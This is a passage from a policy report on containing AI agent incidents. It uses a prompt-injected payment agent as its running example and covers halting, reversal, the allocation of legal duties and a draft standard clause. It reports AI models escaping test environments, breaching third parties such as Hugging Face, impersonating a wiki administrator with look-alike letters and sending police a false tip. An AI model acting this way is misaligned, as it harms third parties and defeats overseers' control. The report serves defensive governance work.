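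The first step is usually to revoke the system's credential at the bank. Without a valid credential, the system's requests will fail even if part of it keeps running. However, some services check only a token's signature and expiry date, not whether the issuer has revoked it, so a revoked token can keep working until it expires. This is a reason to prefer tokens that last an hour over ones that last a month.

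Next, someone must cancel the queued actions, both in the harness and at the bank. Then the company can stop the system, along with any other agents that it started or that rely on its outputs. Before wiping anything, staff should copy the logs, the email and whatever the agent has stored in memory. Restarting the system with the old memory could bring back the injected instructions.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), the company's November account of what it changed, describes a central system in its own laboratory that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

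The 35 seconds start with the order, so they don't include the time it takes to notice that something is wrong. If a faulty system makes *r* payments per unit of time, the number that go out before it stops is roughly

*N* = *r* × (*t*ₙ + *t*ₕ) + *q*

where *t*ₙ is the time to notice, *t*ₕ the time to halt and *q* the number of queued payments that the halt doesn't reach. At 14 payments a day, two days to notice and five payments left in the queue, *N* is 33. Halting in 35 seconds instead of an hour would save fewer than two of those. Noticing a day earlier would save 14, and clearing the queue would save five.

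In a fast system, no human can react quickly enough to help much. Software that sends 400 payments of £5,000 in five minutes will send about 47 more, worth some £235,000, if halting it takes 35 seconds. An automatic limit that trips after the fourth payment is a far better control.

OpenAI also has an advantage over the company because it runs both the models and the computers they work on. The company rents its model through a vendor, so it can stop the model's output only in its own account, and it may need the vendor's support desk to do that. However, it can suspend its own bank key at any hour if somebody on duty knows how and has permission.

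Stopping an action halfway can cause new errors. If a system is halted after the bank has paid an invoice but before the system has marked it as paid, it will find the invoice still marked unpaid when it restarts and pay it again. Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses this by requiring that high-risk systems can be halted "in a safe state". For payments, this means that staff compare the log with the bank's records before anything restarts. For a controller that is filling a tank, it means closing the valve before halting.

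A company that can't tell how far a problem has spread will probably stop more than it needs to. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns in its framework for responding to AI incidents that failing to grasp the scope of impact could lead to "excessive system-wide suspension". It proposes judging systems by their observability and controllability, meaning how well people can see what a system is doing and contain it. If the log records what each payment was based on, the company can hold the two payments that relied on the fraudster's email and keep paying everyone else.

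### Undoing what it did

Reversing an action usually means carrying out a second action that cancels the first. How well that works depends on the connected system and on how much time has passed.

| Action | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a supplier's bank details | Restore the earlier value from the log | Payments made in the meantime |
| Scheduling a payment for Friday | Cancel it at the bank before Friday | Nothing |
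| Sending a payment | Ask the receiving bank to return it | The full loss, if the fraudster has moved the money |
| Deleting a file | Restore it from a backup | Edits made since the backup |
| Emailing a supplier | Send a correction | Whatever the supplier did after reading it |
| Sending personal data outside | None | The recipient's copy |

The change in the first row can be undone only if the log holds the old account number as well as the new one. Many systems record only the latest value, which is enough for daily work but doesn't help undo a change.

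ETSI requires Developers and System Operators to create, test and maintain plans for managing incidents and recovering the AI system. It recommends that System Operators be able to restore "a known good state". A backup can restore Monday morning's supplier records, but it can't recover the money, because that is now in somebody else's system. Similarly, Anthropic could tell the Philadelphia police that the tip was false, but it couldn't withdraw the form.

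For actions that nobody can reverse, the company has to act beforehand by requiring approval, withholding the permission altogether or delaying the action. A 24-hour hold on payments to new accounts gives the company a day to cancel them, and few suppliers mind the wait. The hold helps only if somebody reviews the held payments or a warning reaches the real supplier in time, for instance through an automatic message to the email address that was on file before the account details changed.

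In joint guidance quoted by the software vendor TinyFish, the six agencies advise that, until standards mature, organisations should plan deployments by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". This is sensible for payments, but a company could fairly give efficiency more weight for an agent that sorts a mailbox into folders, since anyone can drag a message back.

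### The ten practices of October 2026

The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October address many of the same points for control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. The previous summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and entered real organisations' systems. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened.

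The agencies group the ten practices into five stages. The last column below applies each one to the accounts-payable system, which is much simpler than the systems the agencies had in mind.

| Stage | Practice | For the accounts-payable system |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | A narrow bank key and a quick way to suspend it |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | A drill in which staff find and halt a fake bad payment |
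| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | An alert when a payment closely follows a change of bank details |
| Detect | 4. Validating and securing the monitors | Test payments that should set off the alert |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence | Copies of the log, the email and the agent's memory |
| Respond | 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Suspending the key and clearing the queue |
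| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before resuming | Retesting the payment rules before issuing a new key |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties | Calls to the bank and the supplier |
| Report | 9. Notifying government | A report to the authorities where one is due |
| Report | 10. Sharing information publicly | An account of the failure that other customers can learn from |

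The first practice has ten parts. Several are familiar, such as least privilege and a strict list of permitted network connections, while others are specific to agents that may try to get around their limits. Organisations should discard computing infrastructure after one use where possible, keep agents from communicating outside intended channels, and look for places where an agent could leave something that survives a restart. They should watch especially for ways to copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or run the model unmonitored. They should also design security expecting that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

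The agencies recommend a written control policy that sets the response to defined scenarios, infrastructure to enforce it automatically, and mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity". They don't specify a time limit. A company's policy could, for example, require suspending the key if the system pays a recently changed account that nobody has confirmed.

The second practice is to use severity scores, drills and independent outside auditors, and to give third parties a channel for reporting incidents. A reporting channel costs almost nothing, and it would have helped the real chair supplier, who noticed the missing money before anyone at the company did.

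The agencies' advice differs most from laboratory practice on monitoring. Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies now rely almost entirely on AI for monitoring in their test environments, because there is too much data for people to read. Both positions seem partly right. People can't read every transcript, but they can test the monitor with planted misbehaviour, and a fixed rule on payments doesn't need AI.

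The guidance also calls for executives to be more personally involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. That suits a restart, but waiting for the chief executive before the first halt would be a mistake. A clerk who sees money leaving for an unknown account should be able to suspend the key and explain later.

It is less clear which incidents count. The agencies give "executing unauthorized financial transactions" as an example of a control incident, but a footnote excludes actions that result from prompt injection, since an adversary instructed them. A payment caused by the fraudster's hidden instructions would therefore be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, with the AI system as its target rather than its source. The press release (NSA, 2026) describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world effects "outside of the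 user's intent", which would include that payment. It also encourages all organisations that use such systems to adopt the practices, a wider audience than the document itself addresses.

The distinction matters for statistics and for reports to government, but it can't guide the response in the first hour. When the clerk sees the payment at 10:45, nobody knows yet whether an email caused it or the agent made it unprompted, and the response is the same either way. The agencies also define a *near-miss*, an event that did no such harm but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. If the bank rejects an uninstructed payment because the account isn't on its list, for example, the company has lost nothing but should still find out why the system attempted it.

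Incident guidance for AI is still changing. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, reports on a May meeting with more than 400 participants. It lists future work, including better ways to collect evidence, clearer responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users, and an update to SP 800-61, NIST's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. An investigator of the chair payment needs four records and may have to get each from a different party: the record of what the model wrote from the AI developer, the harness log from the vendor, the email from the company and the payment details from the bank.

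## Who owes the duties

The AI developer, the software vendor, the company and the bank each hold part of the record of the chair payment, because each runs part of the process that led to it. Other parties can be involved too. Suppose the vendor bought the code behind `create_payment` from a small firm that makes connectors, the tools that link AI systems to banks. A clerk in the company's finance team also uses the system every day and approves the payments the system holds back.

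### What each party controls

| Party | What it controls | What it can't see or control |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | The model's training and testing, and access to the model | The bank key and the company's payment rules |
| Software vendor | The harness, including its tools, checks, approval screen and log | Whether the supplier records are correct |
| Connector maker | What `create_payment` accepts and sends | Which model calls it, and why |
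| Company | The bank key, the supplier records and its own staff | The model and usually the harness code |
| Clerk | The decision on each payment shown for approval | Anything the screen leaves out |
| Bank | Which keys it offers and which requests it accepts | The emails and purchase orders |

The AI developer is the best-known party, but it has little control once the model has written a tool call. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares what four providers of model access (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) documented in May 2026. All four let customers define the format of tool calls. Ansari finds that only OpenAI clearly offers its own sandbox for isolating tools, while the other three give guidance and leave customers to build the isolation themselves. For its command-line tool, Anthropic supplies only a description of the operation, and the customer supplies the machine that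 runs the commands. The comparison may slightly understate what Google offers, since the features Ansari lists for it include quotas for a sandboxed code tool.

A sandbox from the AI developer wouldn't have stopped the chair payment, because the payment went through an approved tool. The AI developer can slow down, suspend or end a customer's access. This is a blunt response to one bad invoice, but it would help if the same attack were working on hundreds of the vendor's customers. Ansari finds that fifteen of twenty possible controls on model use already have a commercial basis, but that they are ready to use only if the deployer cooperates. Controls at the AI developer can therefore support the company's duties but can't replace them.

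### Overlapping roles in the Code and the ETSI standard

Under the UK Code and the ETSI standard, the vendor is a Developer and the company is a System Operator. The AI developer is also a Developer because it creates the model. The vendor may also be a System Operator, since the definition includes businesses that deploy AI for others under contract.

These overlaps make it hard to tell who must act. ETSI requires "Developers and System Operators" to keep permissions narrow. Three organisations in the example fit that description, and each could assume that another had done it. The logging requirement applies to System Operators, so the company is responsible for the log even though the vendor's harness writes it. If a company builds its own system, the UK government's definition makes it both a Developer and a System Operator, but a table of examples in the same Code lists an organisation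 that creates AI for in-house use as a Developer only. By itself, that entry would mean nobody had to keep a log.

A less prominent role, the Data Custodian, may be more useful to the company than either of these. A Data Custodian controls the permissions and integrity of the data an AI system needs, as the company does with its supplier records. ETSI recommends that Developers verify that they have built in the security controls a Data Custodian specified. For example, the company could specify that the AI system must never edit bank details, and the vendor should then check that the product complies. ETSI doesn't require this check, though, and the company has to think of the control first.

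When Developers can't resolve an AI security threat, they must also tell System Operators, who must tell End-users. Prompt injection is such a threat. The warning would go from the AI developer or vendor to the company and then to the clerk, but nobody has to pass it on to the bank.

The connector maker probably has no role, because it neither creates nor deploys AI. The Code also advises that organisations which sell models or components, but play no part in developing or deploying them, are "not likely to be in scope", and refers them to its codes on software and governance. A firm that develops the model it sells is still a Developer. ETSI left out the table containing this advice, so its standard doesn't settle the matter. Either way, most of the work falls on the vendor as the buyer, because it must assess the AI-specific risks of any external component it uses.

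The largest gap concerns the system that the AI acts on. The bank is not an End-user, because it doesn't use the AI system. The only other candidate is "Affected Entities", but the words "not directly affected" in that definition, read literally, exclude both the bank and the Philadelphia police. The European Standard of December 2025 kept this wording unchanged from the Code of January 2025.

Even if "Affected Entities" were read to include the bank, the bank would gain little. ETSI recommends agreeing on the process for helping Affected Entities "in contracts with End-users", and an outsider such as the bank isn't a party to those contracts.

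### Roles in EU law

The AI Act's roles correspond loosely to ETSI's. ETSI notes that Developers can be providers under the Act, System Operators can be deployers, and a System Operator can become a provider by changing the system. Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, puts its own name on one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the Dublin firm set its invoice agent to screen job applicants, the firm would owe the duties of a provider of a high-risk system.

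Article 25 also covers tool suppliers. A firm that supplies tools or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers that publish their tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. This exemption could cover many of the agent tools in public repositories.

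Providers of general-purpose models must give documentation to the companies that build on those models, even for products that aren't high-risk. In the invoice example, the AI developer must therefore document for the vendor what the model can and can't do, but the vendor owes the Dublin firm no security duty under the Act. Ansari cites Kontosis's criticism that the Act puts duties on model developers but leaves accountability for harms at the deployment stage substantially unresolved. The invoice example supports this criticism, but it applies less well to high-risk systems, whose deployers will have to follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs.

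The Cyber Resilience Act is simpler because it makes one party, the manufacturer, responsible for the whole product. As the manufacturer, the vendor must take due care with the connector it bought and report any flaw it finds there to the connector's maker. The company that uses the product has no duties under this Act.

| Party | UK Code and ETSI standard | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
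| AI developer | Developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Usually a component supplier |
| Software vendor | Developer, perhaps also System Operator | Provider | Manufacturer, if customers install the product |
| Connector maker | Probably none | Supplier, if the system is high-risk | Manufacturer, if it sells the connector separately |
| Company | System Operator and Data Custodian | Deployer | User |
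| Clerk | End-user | None, unless the deployer assigns oversight | None |
| Bank | None on a literal reading | None | None |

Both EU laws require notice to some of the people affected. Deployers of most high-risk systems will have to tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them, and manufacturers must tell affected users about an exploited flaw or a severe incident. The bank is neither the subject of a decision nor a user of the vendor's product, so neither rule entitles it to notice.

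### The owner of the connected system

The bank can partly protect itself through its contract with the company. The Philadelphia police had no contract with Anthropic when a Claude model sent them a false tip, so only a general rule could have given them a right to hear about it.

Some security practitioners would object that an owner must defend its system against AI clients just as it does against any other client. Criminals won't announce that they are using an agent, so the owner needs strong access controls and quick detection whatever duties the law puts on honest companies. Government advice to owners takes the same approach. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports new guidance from the US cybersecurity agency on defensive measures, as public bodies and critical infrastructure face more AI-driven attacks.

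This is right for break-ins, but it depends on harmful requests looking different from legitimate ones. The false tip came through a form that the police wanted the public to use. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks together. Some of them imitated an administrator by registering the same username with one Latin letter replaced by a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Few owners of an old wiki would have the staff to notice such a substitution.

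The organisation that runs an agent arguably owes something more to the owner of the system it acts on, because the organisation has more information. It chose to connect the agent and holds the logs, while the owner may have only one odd entry among thousands. The owner could reasonably expect identification, notice and help from the organisation.

Identification means that each request carries a marker showing that an AI agent sent it and who operates the agent. With this marker, the police could have rejected automated tips or put them in a separate queue. The harness should add the marker, since the agents on the wiki were capable of posing as a person. But if owners respond by blocking every agent, operators will have a reason to omit the marker. Identification also doesn't stop dishonest operators.

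The case for requiring notice is stronger, because an owner often can't repair damage it doesn't know about. After reviewing its models' activity online, OpenAI began telling affected third parties on a rolling basis. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company started with cases in which models may have bypassed security controls, impaired a service or otherwise harmed a website. These cases include "agent spam", OpenAI's term for posts by agents on other people's sites, which can alter information there and need cleaning up. OpenAI places agent spam outside the traditional categories of security, so a duty limited to security breaches might not cover it. Voluntary notice can also come late. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for many months before disclosing it.

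A company could report an incident to a government body on time without the owner of the damaged system hearing about it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes incident reporting as typically running one way, from industry to an authority, after the event. It includes affected parties in its account of incident *response*, the work of containing the harm and recovering from it.

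The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include a channel for reports from affected third parties and a practice on coordinating with them. The opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) therefore overstates what they omit when it argues that they leave victims "dangerously exposed". But the practices are not written for a police force that finds a suspicious tip, and because they are voluntary, they give it no right to an answer.

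Courts may decide who pays when an AI agent causes harm. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* describes how two OpenAI models left their test environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 29 September a non-profit law group sued OpenAI in California over the July attack. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the group's allegation that OpenAI broke state law by failing to rein in hundreds of agents it knew were out of control. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the group's argument that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal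 question.

The outcome could also matter to ordinary companies. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that as people come to see such incidents as foreseeable, they will more widely expect companies using agents to have reasonable protections in place. But liability decides who bears the loss, and a judgment years later won't help an owner find the false entries in its database.

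The two positions are compatible. The owner should secure its system because it owes that to its own users, but a weak password doesn't relieve the agent's operator of the duty to notify the owner. Data protection law similarly requires an organisation that suffers a serious breach to tell the people whose data it exposed, whoever was at fault. Extending that idea to connected systems would also suit the companies and groups that advised NIST on agents in March. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists as its leading takeaway from more than 80 comments that NIST should extend the existing regime instead of building a new one. The duty to notify would need a threshold, because an owner who received a notice for every failed page request would soon stop reading them.

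### The duties in the accounts-payable example

A sensible division gives each duty to the party that can carry it out and names one party wherever possible. For the installed version of the accounts-payable system, it might look like this:

| Duty | Who owes it | Nearest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model against injected instructions and disclose the weaknesses that remain | AI developer | ETSI requirement |
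| Suspend model access if an attack spreads across customers | AI developer | Its own usage policy |
| Keep the bank key out of the model's input and leave out unneeded tools | Vendor | ETSI requirement, shared with the company |
| Build the check on each payment | Vendor | None |
| Build an approval screen that shows the account and where it came from | Vendor | ETSI requirement, if approval is a risk control |
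| Write a full log that the model can't alter | Vendor | ETSI requirement to log, on System Operators |
| Identify payment orders as coming from an AI system | Vendor | None |
| Report an exploited flaw to the authorities and to users | Vendor | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Reject malformed calls and document each operation | Connector maker | None specific to AI tools |
| Choose the narrowest key and set the payment limits | Company | ETSI requirement, shared with the vendor |
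| Keep supplier records correct and confirm new accounts | Company | None that clearly applies |
| Give approvers enough time, keep the logs and review them | Company | ETSI, partly a recommendation |
| Suspend the key, clear the queue and restore the records | Company, with the vendor's help | ETSI requirement to have a plan |
| Tell the bank and the supplier, and help them recover | Company, with the vendor's log | ETSI recommendation |
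| Read each request and refuse doubtful ones | Clerk | Employment contract |
| Offer narrow keys, enforce their limits and act on fraud reports | Bank | Its contract with the company and banking law |

Checking each payment is the duty most likely to be neglected because the vendor and the company each leave it to the other. The vendor has to build the check because the company can't change the harness, but the company has to set the rules because the vendor doesn't know which suppliers are new or who confirms a changed account. A check that is switched off by default does little for a company that never changes the settings. It would be better to switch it on by default and require the company to record its reasons for turning it off.

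The chair supplier shouldn't have to work out which of these parties made the mistake. It sold forty chairs to the company, which still owes it £4,800 after paying a fraudster. The company should pay and then try to recover the money from the vendor if the harness was at fault. A small company may find that the vendor's standard terms rule this out, and the vendor may have just as little bargaining power with the AI developer. That is a good reason to put the vendor's duties in a standard or a law instead of leaving them to each contract.

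Who owes each duty depends on who builds and runs the system. A company that writes its own harness takes on all the vendor's duties that apply to in-house software. If it runs a downloaded model on its own computers, no AI developer can suspend access in an emergency, so the company needs its own way to shut the model down.

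## How to draft an explicit requirement

In the accounts-payable example, no existing rule clearly requires anyone to check each payment before the bank makes it. A standards body could require this check in a single clause, but several serious organisations think existing security rules already cover most of what that clause would require.

### Whether anyone needs new text

According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026), slides for a public meeting, the controls that AI systems need "will largely be similar to those required for any type of software". Many organisations already know the controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, and NIST considers them flexible enough for AI. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its partner agencies strongly recommend that organisations fit agent risks into their existing security model. Cybersecurity Dive reports that industry groups,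 including the Bank Policy Institute and the software association BSA, made similar requests to NIST, such as mapping new guidance to existing publications.

The controls are familiar, since finance departments compared invoices with orders long before AI. But a company may have no duty to use a control it knows about.

Detailed rules also go out of date. Before publishing the final Code, the UK government removed a requirement to review AI security training material every six months because it found fixed time periods too prescriptive. It also deleted a provision on the features that make machine-learning systems complex, to keep the Code relevant as the technology changed.

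The government declined to add sub-provisions for similar reasons, and cited public support for the existing level of detail. But only 45 per cent of the 107 people and organisations that answered the question thought the draft had enough detail, while 32 per cent thought it didn't and 23 per cent didn't know. The government called the 45 per cent a majority, though it was only the largest group. Among the 48 supporters who explained their answer, the most common theme was a need for more detail, including sub-provisions.

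The consultation also shows that people read security provisions differently. Some respondents misinterpreted the focus of the principle on user interactions, several differed on how to read a provision on informing users, and the words "inputs and outputs" in the logging provision caused confusion. Since respondents disagreed even about the written text, they would be unlikely to agree on whether a duty to "withstand" attacks implies a check on each payment.

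Buyers can't be relied on to fill the gap by contract. *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, the May 2024 consultation document from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes a survey of 350 businesses that were using or considering AI. When asked whether they expected AI companies to build in any particular security features, 39 per cent said no and 33 per cent were unsure.

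*Agent Security RFI*, a response to NIST's request for information, argues for treating agents differently from ordinary software because they "interpret inputs and select their own actions". An engineer can review a conventional payment program before launch and know roughly what it will do with an invoice, but much of an agent's review has to wait until it proposes the payment. The response also predicts that without mature frameworks, adoption will either stall or continue unchecked until a serious breach.

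The UK consultation provides only limited support for a new clause on outputs that trigger actions. The government received 123 responses, and half of the 100 that answered the relevant question wanted provisions that the draft lacked. But the themes the government lists are ethics, data security, subjects outside security, more detail and the end of a system's life, none of which is about such outputs. Opponents of the government's overall approach also disagreed with each other, as some saw no need for a new standard while others wanted mandatory requirements at once.

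A short explicit clause still seems justified, mainly because an auditor can't test a duty that companies have to infer. The stronger evidence for the clause is the Code's drafting history.

### What the UK government removed from its draft

The May 2024 draft contained wording much closer to a check on actions than anything in the final Code.

| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Final Code, January 2025 |
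|---|---|---|
| Permissions on other systems | Shall: only what the system needs, with narrowly limited identities and external fail-safes "if necessary" | Shall: only what the system needs, now also covering data sources; no mention of identities or fail-safes |
| Safeguards on outputs | Shall: "effective safeguards around model outputs through non-AI components and processes" | Should: capabilities for human oversight |
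| What outputs may contain | Should: only the information needed downstream | Should: test whether outputs reveal the model or its data, or give users unintended influence |
| Logging | Should: all inputs and outputs | Shall: system and user actions |

The second row matters most. An authorisation check on payments is a safeguard around a model's output that uses a non-AI component. If the government had kept that provision, an auditor could have asked a company to identify its safeguard, and a company with no check between its model and the bank would have struggled to answer.

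The consultation response doesn't explain why the safeguard was removed. It says that some respondents had misread the principle, that others worried about the burden, and that the text was rewritten to reflect human oversight. Opposition can't have been widespread, since 84 per cent of those who answered supported including the principle. The response also says that wording was added to the permissions provision to clarify its scope, but doesn't mention that two sentences were cut from it.

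The draft provision was a better starting point than the final text, but restoring it wouldn't be enough. It didn't include a test for whether a safeguard was "effective". It allowed "processes" as well as components and didn't require the safeguard to work before the action took effect, so a company could have argued that a monthly review of payments met it.

The logging provision changed from a recommendation to a duty, but it also became narrower because it no longer mentions inputs, such as the email that led to a payment.

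### Effect or "agent"

Any such clause needs a trigger, the condition that makes it apply. The obvious trigger, "AI agent", is a poor one. In its request for information, NIST describes an agent system as at least one generative model with software that lets it take "a range of discretionary actions". The invoice-scoring rule involves neither a generative model nor discretion, so the clause would not cover it. A vendor could also avoid the clause by calling its product "workflow automation".

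Labels also change quickly. NIST's draft taxonomy, released in November 2026, covers attacks on "Agentic SI Systems", a name few people would have recognised a year earlier.

A trigger based on effect avoids both problems. An auditor can check whether the bank account, the supplier records or the state of a valve changed after the output. NIST used this approach when it limited its request to agents that can cause persistent changes outside themselves.

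The drawback of an effect-based clause is that it also covers minor actions. For example, a spam filter changes data when it moves a message to another folder. The clause therefore has to require less for minor actions than for serious ones.

### Who must act, and how firmly

Each duty should name one party. For the payment check, one duty should require the Developer to build the software, and another should require the System Operator to write its rules.

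ETSI doesn't allow "must" in its standards except in direct citations, so a binding clause needs "shall". But "shall" achieves little if the rest of the sentence weakens the duty. In the UK draft, System Operators "should seek to apply" controls to the risks they found. The final Code and the ETSI standard changed this to "shall apply", but still let operators choose controls according to cost and their own tolerance for risk.

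It is better to make a duty depend on a fact that the company can't choose, such as whether a supplier's bank details changed in the past 30 days. ETSI's strongest duty on human oversight depends instead on which controls the company chooses.

### Outcome or method

An outcome requirement states the result and leaves the means open. It stays relevant as technology changes, but proving that a model-based system meets it is hard. Suppose a standard required that fewer than 1 per cent of prompt injection attacks succeed. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of no successes in *n* independent attempts would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent only at *n* = 299. So a tester would need about 300 failed attacks in a row to be reasonably confident that the system complied. The result would apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, and new attacks can succeed far more often,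 as they did in CAISI's hijacking tests.

A method requirement specifies a technique, such as a particular filter or a particular design for separating models. Compliance is easy to test, but the technique may be obsolete in two years, and the requirement could stop a company from using something better.

A good compromise is to require that software outside the model compare the exact action with written rules before the connected system receives it. This specifies what the safeguard does and where it sits, but lets the company choose how to build it, whether with elaborate tracking of where each value came from or with twenty lines of ordinary code. Similar ideas already have support. The Technology Policy Institute lists "a deterministic enforcement/policy layer" among the most repeated concrete requests in the filings to NIST, along with narrow credentials, monitoring with rollback, and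 human oversight that increases with risk.

The table below compares existing wording with a version that an auditor could test at the chair company. The existing wording in the second row comes from the 2024 UK draft, and in the other rows it comes from the ETSI standard.

| Existing wording | Testable wording | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions "only provided as required for functionality" | The bank key shall allow payments only to accounts on a list that the AI system cannot edit | Order a payment to an unlisted account |
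| "Effective safeguards around model outputs" | Software outside the model shall block a payment that matches no unpaid order | Submit the same invoice twice |
| "Capabilities to enable human oversight" | A named member of staff shall approve the first payment to a changed account, after seeing the account number and the date of the change | Change an account and order a payment of £1 |
| "Log system and user actions" | The software shall log the full tool call, its inputs and the rule that allowed it before the bank receives the call | Cut the connection to the bank during a payment and read the log |
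| An incident management plan | No new or queued payment shall leave more than ten minutes after an order to halt | Hold a drill with a payment in the queue |

The wordings in the middle column are too specific for a general standard, since most AI systems don't pay suppliers. The standard can instead state what the rules must cover and require each System Operator to write rules as specific as these. The auditor then tests the company against its own rules. This also partly answers the objection about prescriptive text, because the details that go out of date fastest stay in a document the company can change quickly.

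### Tiers

A clause that requires human approval should consider both an action's impact and its reversibility, because the two don't always go together. An email can't be unsent, so a clause based only on reversibility would require a person to approve every routine reminder. A clause based only on the amount of money moved would miss a change to a supplier's bank details, which moves no money and takes seconds to reverse but can redirect every later payment.

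| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm if wrong | Filing an email: narrow permissions and a record | Asking a supplier for a delivery note: the same, with a simple check on the recipient |
| Serious harm if wrong | Changing bank details: a check and a person's approval | Paying a new account: a check and a person's approval, perhaps with a delay |

A company that is free to sort its own actions into tiers could put them all in the lowest-impact tier, so the clause needs a minimum list of actions that always count as high-impact. The company also has to add up related actions. Otherwise, four payments of £4,500 would each be treated as smaller than one of £5,000, even though they total £18,000.

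### A model clause

The following clause is an example written for this report, and no standards body has proposed it. It uses ETSI's roles and starts from the definition of an action-triggering output.

1. *Trigger.* This clause applies when another system carries out an AI system's output without a separate human decision, and this changes data, money, access, software or equipment.
2. *Permissions.* The System Operator shall list the AI system's tasks and give it only the permissions that those tasks need. The System Operator shall remove any permission that the system has not used for three months, unless it records a reason to keep it.
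3. *Check.* The Developer shall provide software outside the model that compares each exact action with the System Operator's written rules before a connected system receives it. The software shall block an action that breaks a rule or that it cannot assess.
4. *Approval.* The System Operator shall list the high-impact actions. A person with authority shall approve the exact action before a connected system receives it.
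5. *Record.* The Developer shall ensure that software logs each action, its inputs, the rule that allowed or blocked it, and the result. The AI system shall not be able to change the log.
6. *Halt.* The System Operator shall be able to stop new actions and cancel queued ones within a time that it has set in writing and tested in the past year.
7. *Evidence.* The System Operator shall keep its rules and the results of its tests. The tests shall include, for every rule, at least one action that the software ought to block.

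Part 3 requires less than Wu and colleagues' *From Intent to Execution Grant*, which also requires valid evidence and a single-use grant. A company that met the paper's conditions would also meet part 3.

Part 7 asks for blocked actions because a check that approves everything will pass any test made up only of good payments.

### Hard cases

A bank's fraud model might give a card transaction a risk score of 0.98, after which ordinary software freezes the account. The clause applies because the output changes the customer's access to their money. Freezing an account belongs on the high-impact list because a wrongful freeze does serious harm, but part 4 would then make the bank wait for a person while a thief spends the money.

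Part 4 should therefore let a person review the action afterwards if waiting would cause greater harm and the bank can reverse the action. It should also set a deadline for that review, since otherwise it might never happen, and give the customer a way to reach the reviewer.

Part 3 has a different problem here, because no record shows whether the suspicion is correct and the software therefore has nothing to compare the score with. The software can still limit how many accounts a mistake affects. If a faulty update made the model try to freeze 50,000 accounts in an hour, a rule that suspends automatic freezes after the first 500 would prevent the other 49,500.

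For *generated code that runs automatically*, the clause has the opposite fault and covers too much. A programming agent might write and run a hundred short programs in an afternoon to test an idea. Each one changes data somewhere, if only in a temporary file, so the clause applies to all of them. Computer scientists have proved that no software can determine in advance what every possible program will do, and part 3 requires the software to block whatever it can't assess. Read literally, the clause would end automatic testing of code.

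The remedy is to exclude effects that stay inside a sandbox with no credentials or network connection. The clause applies once something leaves the sandbox, for example when the agent copies a finished program to the company's live website.

The clause rightly doesn't apply to a *draft email that a person sends* when that person makes a separate decision to send it. For example, the AI system writes a message to the chair supplier, and a clerk reads it, changes a line and presses "send". The case is harder if the clerk selects 200 drafts and sends them all with one click, without opening any, because the clerk has arguably not made 200 separate decisions.

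The same words in part 1 cause a more serious problem. If a person approves a payment under part 4, that approval is a separate human decision, so part 1 no longer covers the payment. The duties to limit permissions and keep a log then stop applying to the actions that most need them. A vendor could avoid the whole clause by adding an "approve" button to every action.

The trigger should therefore cover an action even if a person approves it first. An email would be exempt only if the person who sends it has seen the full text and could have changed it. The revised clause covers more than strictly action-triggering outputs, but that seems acceptable because it closes the loophole.

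The first version covers too little because it may miss a *read-only query that leaks data*. Suppose an AI sales assistant has permission to read customer contracts but not to edit them. It looks up the price in one contract, then fetches a web page whose address contains that price, which lets the website's owner read it. No money has moved and no record at the company has changed, so part 1 arguably doesn't apply. NIST's phrase "persistent changes" is similarly unclear, although a lawyer could argue that the new line in the website's log is a persistent change.

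Adding disclosure to the list of effects fixes this. The wider trigger will also cover ordinary web searches, since each one sends a few words to a search engine. That is tolerable because the company can write a simple rule for part 3, such as allowing requests only to listed websites or blocking all outside requests once the assistant has opened a confidential contract.

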